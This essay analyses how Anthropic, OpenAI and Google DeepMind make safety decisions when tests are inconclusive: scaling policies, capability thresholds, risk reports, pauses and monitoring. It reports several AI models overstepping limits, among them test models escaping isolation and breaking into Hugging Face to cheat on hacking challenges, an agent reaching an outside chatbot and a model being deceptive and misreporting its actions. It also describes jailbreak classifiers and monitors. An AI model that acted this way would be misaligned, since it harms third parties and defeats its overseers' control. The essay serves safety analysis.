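OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of those was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. It did no harm only because it timed out, so OpenAI's severity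 rating seems too low.

OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The account supports staged rollout, because OpenAI found the problems while few people were using the model and it could still be withdrawn. But the account omits how many sessions the model ran, how long they lasted and how many went wrong. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether several weeks without a serious attempt rule out a rate of one serious failure in 100 sessions or one in 10,000.

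### What agents' records lack

Raw counts of incidents can't replace such numbers. For driverless cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the monthly count was rising very slightly while the rate per mile was falling, although neither trend was statistically significant. Incident reports about agents have the same problem. If reports double in a year, agents may have become more dangerous, or they may have become safer while people used them four times as much.

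Failure rates are easier to estimate for driverless cars than for software agents because companies can count miles, police and highway records show how often human drivers crash on the same streets, and federal rules require companies to report their crashes. But IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined were comparable to crashes that people would report, and Waymo was the only company that volunteered its driverless mileage. California's new rules require companies to report miles traveled, which should help.

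Agents often have none of these advantages. A session can last a minute or a week, and an agent that can only read files isn't comparable to one that can make payments. Hardly anyone knows how often human programmers delete the wrong database, so it is hard to say whether agents do it more or less often. Failures can also go unnoticed for months, and companies mostly decide which ones to publish.

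Operators could fix part of this without waiting for a regulator by recording the hours each version runs, what it can access, and the type and severity of every failure. They could also give human staff a sample of the same tasks and check both sets of results the same way, which would provide at least a rough human baseline.

Safeguards also leave a gap in the record, because stopping an action hides what it would have led to. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a car's monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, this doesn't show that braking was necessary. To find out, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The operator of a software agent can do this by running some of the blocked actions in an isolated copy of the system, where they can't do damage.

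## Anthropic's decisions when its tests were inconclusive

A model might pose a danger on the day of its release, before there are any records of its use. To assess such dangers, a company has to rely on tests it runs beforehand, and these may be inconclusive. Anthropic has published its rules for this situation since 2023 and has explained several of the decisions it made under them.

### If-then commitments

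In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to match its safeguards to its models' abilities. The policy dealt with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths that wouldn't have happened without the model. It set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's models at the time needed only ASL-2 safeguards. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

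A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, if a model crossed one, the company had to have the next level's safeguards ready, or else stop training more capable models or delay their release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy. A footnote in the policy added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

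Such a rule works only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. The 2023 policy set the threshold for self-copying at a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, and Anthropic's early method also kept a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing could support such a precise margin.

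The rule that replaced it, which appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), required Anthropic to make a case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways the model could cause harm, show that it lacked the necessary skills, and test versions without safety training, because that training might hide those skills. If Anthropic couldn't make the case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

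This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and sets a definite consequence for uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how sure the developer has to be. The model must be "unlikely" to reach the threshold, and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be well below this threshold, but had noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons.

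Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It was stronger on tests about acquiring viruses and behaved in more worrying ways in sessions with expert red-teamers. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, another new model, improved less, and Anthropic kept it under ASL-2 safeguards.

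None of this showed that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards but could no longer rule it out, so it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. It did rule out a need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

The main new safeguard was classifiers that read users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic meant them to stop *universal jailbreaks*, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defenses. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks because experts had told it that making weapons takes a long time, so an attacker would need help over many conversations. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards, paid people to report jailbreaks, and exempted some vetted users from the blocking.

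Other safeguards protected the model's weights, the numbers that someone would have to steal to run it without classifiers. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access. It also began to limit how fast data could leave its systems, because the weights are so large that copying them through a slow connection would take a long time.

Anthropic therefore responded to the uncertainty by strengthening the safeguards, and it still released the model. Some invented numbers show why that can be the right response. Suppose Opus 4 without the safeguards would cause $1 billion of expected harm a year if it is above the threshold, and none if it is below. The safeguards prevent 90% of that harm and cost $10 million a year in computing and wrongly blocked requests. They are worth having if the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds about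 1.1%. A company that puts this chance between 5% and 60% doesn't need a narrower estimate to justify the safeguards.

The safeguards also make the uncertainty less important. They reduce the expected harm from $50–600 million a year to $5–60 million, although nobody has learned anything more about the model.

Relying on safeguards when tests are inconclusive works only if the safeguards are as good as the company thinks. In 2023 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to release an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. By 2025 red-teaming had to show only that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic's testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company said it knew how to fix. Those jailbreaks might have been a reason to wait under the demand for proof that Littlewood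 and Strigini discussed for aircraft in 1993, or even under the plain wording of the 2023 policy.

Anthropic also narrowed the security standard on May 14, days before the release, by excluding employees with privileged access to the weights. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic invited suspicion by changing the standard just before it had to meet it.

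The decision is also weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause, because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready in time. Anthropic had begun preparing them after releasing Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether it would need them. That preparation is the part of the episode most worth copying, because a developer with no safeguards ready has to either release the model without them or not release it.

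### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic said it might remove the extra safeguards if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, its tests had become less able to settle such questions. In a post about version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

Anthropic gave biology as an example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results.

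Inconclusive test results caused little trouble inside Anthropic, where the rule was to add safeguards when in doubt. But the company had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and being unable to rule out that a model had crossed one turned out to be a weak argument for action.

The same uncertainty can justify a cheap precaution and leave the case for an expensive one unresolved. In the earlier example, a $10 million safeguard is worth having at any probability of danger from 5% to 60%. If Anthropic wanted the whole industry to accept a $300 million measure that would prevent $1 billion of harm if the models are dangerous, the measure would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 30%, which is near the middle of that range. Someone who thinks the probability is 10% can reasonably refuse, and Anthropic has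 no evidence to prove them wrong.

Anthropic said it also rewrote the policy because American politics had turned against regulation and because it might be impossible for one company to meet the requirements for the most capable models. It cited the research organization RAND, which describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". That level is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply with them easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

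Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still plans to keep its ASL-3 safeguards or better ones, but it no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind its models.

### Would pausing alone make the world safer?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, explains why the company dropped that promise. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the world might become less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

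Whether the argument holds depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose Anthropic's models account for 30% of the total risk from the industry, and a pause would remove that entire share. The pause would lower the total unless the risk from rivals rose by more than 43%. That could happen if customers moved to a company with much weaker safeguards, but it isn't obvious that they would.

A pause might even slow rivals down. Anthropic's own August 2026 report describes how its work speeds up other developers, who copy its models' outputs, use Claude in their research and attract investment by pointing to what is possible. The blogger thezvi (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies push harder when they are behind. Every leading developer can also make the same argument against pausing. If all of them do, none will pause, even if each would prefer that they all paused.

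Anthropic responds to this second problem with conditional promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk as well as they do.

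The most likely case is probably between these two, where rivals are close behind and nobody is sure how careful they are. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in that case, though it would "strongly consider" doing so. It admits that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which case applies. The 2025 rule required Anthropic to add safeguards when it was unsure about its own model, whereas the conditional promises let it continue when it is unsure about its competitors.

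Anthropic's best defense is that a promise it couldn't keep, or could keep only by making itself irrelevant, would have given people false assurance. The new policy at least makes clear what the company will do alone. The best argument against the policy is that commitments are meant to bind a company when it would rather not keep them. thezvi wants developers to honor a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why it doesn't. But thezvi also accepts that rules nobody could relax would have to be weak from the start.

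A change to one threshold in May 2026 supports the critics. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons had covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups, but Anthropic narrowed it to models that could substitute for scarce human experts. In August it reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger it worries about. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic made the change because it understood the danger better or because the change was convenient. Reporting the results under both wordings for a year would have made this easier to judge.

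### What a Risk Report must contain

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

The rules are stricter if the risk from the whole industry is high and a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic adds little to it. The chief executive then can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also request an outside review, but it didn't for the August report.

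These rules don't require Anthropic to state a range of plausible risks or how confident it is. They also don't specify whether it should weigh the benefits against its best estimate of the risk or against something nearer the worst case. In its first *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risks were low and that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", but it didn't put numbers on the costs or the benefits.

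### The August 2026 report

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Senior people at the company disagreed about the change.

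The argument for a low rating divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behavior, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Each part is calculated by multiplying how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm the safeguards would miss. If each of those three numbers is uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of up to 1,000.

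Much of the argument depends on Anthropic noticing misbehavior. thezvi doubts that it would, because models in its tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a review found the problem. thezvi agrees that uncertainty was a good reason to raise the rating, and leans toward "medium".

Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment of a model it calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. When a model already gets nearly every question right, a much better one can't score noticeably higher. The remaining measures gave different impressions of Model 2. On a general index of ability, its lead over Claude Mythos 5 was equivalent to about a month of progress, according to thezvi. It correctly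 diagnosed problems that Anthropic's researchers had once solved 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but uncertainty isn't the reason. The company told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release. Anthropic first tried Model 2 in a few places with better controls, and now uses it heavily for its own coding and research. Internal use is itself a wide permission, because a model that helps build its successors could do lasting damage even if it is never released.

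The most serious disclosure was that, from May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers used to justify releasing Opus 4 did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no routine review could have caught the problem. Many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker.

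Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clear misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how many dangerous conversations the search missed. Reading a random sample of the rest wouldn't reveal much, because even if 3,000 sampled exchanges were all harmless, there could still be 133,000 harmful ones among 133 million. Planting known dangerous conversations would be a better check.

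Anthropic concluded that the gap made it more likely that other similar problems existed. It also raised its February rating for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". This was the right lesson to draw, because in May 2025 the company had been careful about uncertainty over what Opus 4 could do but had missed a failure in the safeguard it was relying on instead.

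thezvi had been skeptical of Risk Reports but now thinks that was a mistake, because Anthropic revealed several embarrassing failures that it could have kept secret. This is a real advantage of the new policy. Outsiders can at least use these disclosures to judge how often Anthropic's safeguards fail, which they couldn't have learned from a promise to pause.

### How much a word can hide

Anthropic first rated misalignment risk in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The wording of its ratings has changed little since, despite large changes in its models.

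| Date | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview kept the main rating at "very low" in April, although Anthropic thought the risk had risen. In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A reader who saw only the ratings would have missed the increase in risk that Anthropic saw in April and misunderstood the August change.

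A one-word rating also can't show that one kind of evidence got better while another got worse. Suppose a new model breaks out of its sandbox far less often than the last one, but more often suspects that it is being tested. The first change points to a lower risk, while the second makes the test results a weaker guide to real use. A rating that stays at "low" hides both changes.

Anthropic also does not strictly define its words for levels of risk, as thezvi points out. In June, the company corrected the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" while the main text gave it as "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). The mistake would have been easier to notice if each word had stood for a range of probabilities.

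The range behind a rating can be wide, as Anthropic's figures for new kinds of biological weapons show. thezvi reports that the company put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. For ten such groups, the total is between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the lowest and highest estimates that thezvi quotes.

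The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400. If the weapon would do $20 trillion of damage, the expected loss is about $100 million a year at the low end and $40 billion at the high end. Many precautions would waste money at the low end but save far more than they cost at the high end.

In February Anthropic rated this risk "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which is more informative than "low" alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, goes further in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, judging whether a report contains enough information and sound reasoning separately from whether METR agrees with the conclusion.

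Anthropic could publish a range of probabilities alongside its one-word rating, together with the level of risk at which it would withdraw a permission. Readers could then see whether the uncertainty matters to the decision. One objection to publishing numbers is that they would look more precise than they are. Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on a probability for the dangers of automated AI research, for example. A wide range would show that disagreement, which a one-word rating hides.

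## Decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic mostly responded to inconclusive tests by adding safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI couldn't tell how dangerous one of its models was, and stopped part of its work until it had better safeguards and more evidence.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy. It deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability, with two capability thresholds for each: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

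A model at the High threshold makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented threat. In cybersecurity, that means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or planning and carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development too, and must "halt further development" until it has specified them. Fortune (2025) reported that the older version of the policy ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

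An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. The group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. OpenAI's framework treats test scores as a lower bound on ability, and under it staff are to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But its rules for deciding whether a model has crossed one don't cover what happens if the research is inconclusive.

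In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with High safeguards for biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold. By December it was planning as though each new model could pose a High risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. The burden of this precaution was fairly small, mainly extra filters and some wrongly refused requests, and OpenAI could reuse most of the safeguards for the next model. Treating a model as Critical is a far greater burden, because the prescribed response is to stop.

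### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had recently learned that its controls were weaker than it had thought. In July 2026, models it was testing escaped from their isolated systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release. The models were trying to cheat on the ExploitGym hacking challenges by finding the answers elsewhere.

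Agents first reached the internet without permission on May 26, and a team at OpenAI noticed unauthorized access around then. The leaders who handled the later problems didn't know how much that access mattered. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI's security team fixed the faults it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. Agents were back on the internet by July 8. OpenAI's monitoring didn't issue an alert until July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

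Letting the tests resume amounted to granting permission under wide uncertainty. The security team knew that one service had failed, but not how far the agents had got or what other routes they might find. A longer investigation would have delayed some internal tests, but skipping it put another company's systems at risk, so getting the missing information was probably worth the delay.

The incident also shows how much a failure rate can depend on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on a message board the agents had improvised, so a task the models had never solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one they had solved. A developer might naturally tidy up a test by leaving out the seemingly impossible tasks, but would then have seen far less of the behavior that led to the break-in.

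### August 7: Critical ability not ruled out

Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, was not involved in the break-in. But on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before.

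OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the release could be delayed as a result, and that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House.

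This decision was precautionary and proportionate. Nobody had shown that Astra was Critical, but a model with that ability could do lasting damage from inside a badly secured laboratory, as a less capable model had just demonstrated. Pausing only the poorly protected work removed much of that danger with far less disruption than a full halt.

The disruption would have been even smaller if the controls had been ready. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. The company was still rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic didn't have to stop because it had prepared its stronger safeguards before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 would need them.

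### August 18: smaller runs before the largest one

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run while smaller ones tested the safeguards and gathered evidence about the models' behavior. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. It also wrote that OpenAI had determined Astra was a Critical risk, although the company had said only that it might be one.

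The two-week pause was also a precaution, since OpenAI used the time to secure its systems. Holding back the largest run in favor of smaller ones is closer to value-of-information reasoning, because the small runs cost less and their results could change the decision about the large one.

How much small runs could reveal depends on whether misbehavior appears early in training. OpenAI found in its investigation that complex cheating and unauthorized communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. If some bad behavior starts at one attempt in 100,000 and doubles every week, it occurs once in 25,000 attempts after two weeks, and a test of 3,000 attempts has an 89% chance of missing it. After eight weeks it occurs about once in 390 attempts, and the same test should find seven or eight cases. Small runs are a good way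 to check that the monitors and barriers work, but they are less useful for predicting what a much longer run will produce. The long run needs its own checks along the way, with the option to stop.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. Suppose, hypothetically, that this computing costs $100 million a month, a serious incident would cost $500 million, and monitoring would prevent 80% of such incidents. Monitoring then costs $20 million a month and pays for itself if the chance of an incident is above 5% a month. A company that had just had an incident could hardly dismiss a chance that high. OpenAI described the effect of the pauses only as "great cost and delays" to its research.

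If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In these cases, the burden of proof falls on continuing the work, which is sensible because a mistaken pause usually wastes a few hours of computing, while a real breach can spread to other companies.

### August 28 and September 1: restart and release

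OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, explaining that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It didn't cite any finding from the smaller runs. OpenAI may have learned a lot from them, but outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have kept the large run on hold. If it wouldn't have, the smaller runs were a delay rather than a real stage.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, 25 days after first raising the possibility. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones, where it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

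In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon. The harm a model does depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities, and OpenAI was unsure about both when it held Astra back in early August. By September it knew that Astra had the dangerous ability, but believed it had good enough evidence that the safeguards would contain it.

As part of that evidence, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, an attacker would need about 26 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting past Astra, and about five to get past Sol. Because refusals at that rate would slow an attacker but not stop one, OpenAI also relied on classifiers, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, and monitors that can halt the model if it exceeds its authority. Astra had also left the decoys alone in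 the test that OpenAI based on the break-in.

OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and widen access for defenders later. A staged release limits how many people can misuse a model, but a single malicious tester could still do great damage, so the choice of testers matters more than their number. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt other users' legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security.

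### GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of decision

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed a high level of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authority and one of whether it reported its actions properly.

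This decision differs from the August pause because OpenAI had unfavorable evidence about the model, rather than too little evidence. Suppose the older model oversteps its authority in 30 of 50,000 test tasks, the new one does so in 60, and the company's limit is 40. The new model's true rate is probably between 46 and 77 in 50,000. That whole range is over the limit, so more testing would only confirm the result, and the company should refuse wider permissions even if it ignores the uncertainty.

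In August, by contrast, a precise answer could have changed what OpenAI did. If tests had shown that Astra was clearly below the Critical threshold, much of the paused work could have continued under the old controls. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch when a model does badly, but little evidence of what the company will do when it doesn't know how a model will behave.

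### From training to release

OpenAI set out its general approach in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI changes its safeguards as it gives a model more permissions. During research, it doesn't yet trust the model to behave, so it keeps the model off the internet and monitors everything it does. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) explains in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that employees then use the model outside this isolation, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model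 behaves as intended and whether monitors would notice if it didn't. Before public release, it runs more tests, reviews the alerts from internal use, and sends its most capable models to outside testers.

This is a staged rollout in which each stage also has a different main protection, so an error in one kind of evidence is less likely to undermine the whole sequence. But the early stages can't provide all the evidence needed for the later ones. For example, employees rarely try to make a model do harm, so a period of internal use without incidents is weak evidence that the model will withstand attackers.

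OpenAI had already needed to use the new controls. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

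The small escape in September did far less harm than the July incident, but OpenAI responded much more cautiously. In July it had fixed the known fault and carried on. In September it took the escape as a sign that there might be other gaps, and kept its best models idle for 11 days while it looked for them. The September response fits the evidence better, because one unexpected failure makes it more likely that there are others.

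OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but stopping the September agent took hours, and most of that time passed after a person had started looking. Because a faster shutdown doesn't help much if people hesitate to order it, the November rules pause the work automatically whenever a monitor finds that a research model has reached the internet. The output of the most capable research models also stops if the shutdown system becomes unavailable.

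By then a Critical rating no longer meant a halt. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave both of its new GPT-6.2 models that rating for cybersecurity. Once every leading model is past a threshold, the threshold can't distinguish between them, and the decision depends entirely on how well the safeguards work. Their effectiveness is harder to measure than a model's ability because safeguards have to withstand attacks nobody has tried yet.

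### A shared limit for the industry

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Even with those conditions, one careless company could lower the standard for others.

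In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all leading developers agree not to go past a certain level of general AI ability until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). One way to do so would be to develop a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

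Pachocki would measure general ability partly by *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as in the formula, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 50% on average (a geometric average).

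The proposal addresses a kind of uncertainty that ordinary testing can't reduce. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them. A measure of general progress can at least indicate that surprises are becoming more likely. But relying on it may also stop a harmless model, because predicting text well isn't dangerous in itself.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a total loss of 0.9 per word. The one that uses 1.3 tokens per word has a log-perplexity of 0.69 per token, while the one that uses 1.5 has 0.60 and would appear to have passed the limit long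 ago. Measuring loss per character on the same unpublished text would remove most of this problem.

Later that month OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a series of such limits, at which developers would show that their safeguards were adequate. They did not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Those details determine whether a developer with inconclusive results could go ahead.

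### Google DeepMind's early warnings

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose safety policies include capability thresholds, among them Google DeepMind, which calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, adds a lower alert threshold for each level. A model that scores above the alert threshold on the company's "early warning" tests might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. In the first version of the framework, the company aimed to repeat the tests whenever effective computing power had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further fine-tuning.

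Suppose, as an invented example, that the critical level corresponds to solving 80% of a set of tasks. Models improve by up to 10 percentage points between rounds, and better prompts could add another 15 points to a measured score. The alert should then be set at 55%, a margin of 25 points. A model that scores just under 55% might really be capable of almost 70%, and its successor of almost 80% by the next round, which is still below the critical level. Whether the margin is large enough depends on how well the company forecasts its own progress. If models improve by 20 points between rounds instead, one could pass the critical level before any alert goes off.

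Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks in 2025. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google again found a model above the alert threshold for cyberattacks but below the critical level. Google released both models.

An alert therefore prompts the company to prepare while it still has time, without blocking a permission. The preparation is useful even if the next model is harmless. An alert that required OpenAI to have Critical-level controls ready in advance could have shortened its August pause. But an alert can stay on for several models in a row. After that it provides no new warning, and the company needs a harder test to tell how close its models are to the level that matters.

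### Companies as judges of their own uncertainty

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both decide for themselves whether the evidence about their models is good enough. The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for shelving the model but calls it "negligent and naive" to let any private company make such decisions. Having the best model on the market is worth a lot of money, and some of OpenAI's users promised to switch to Anthropic after the news. Jackson also notes that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had waited weeks to tell Australian officials about a breach of government medical data.

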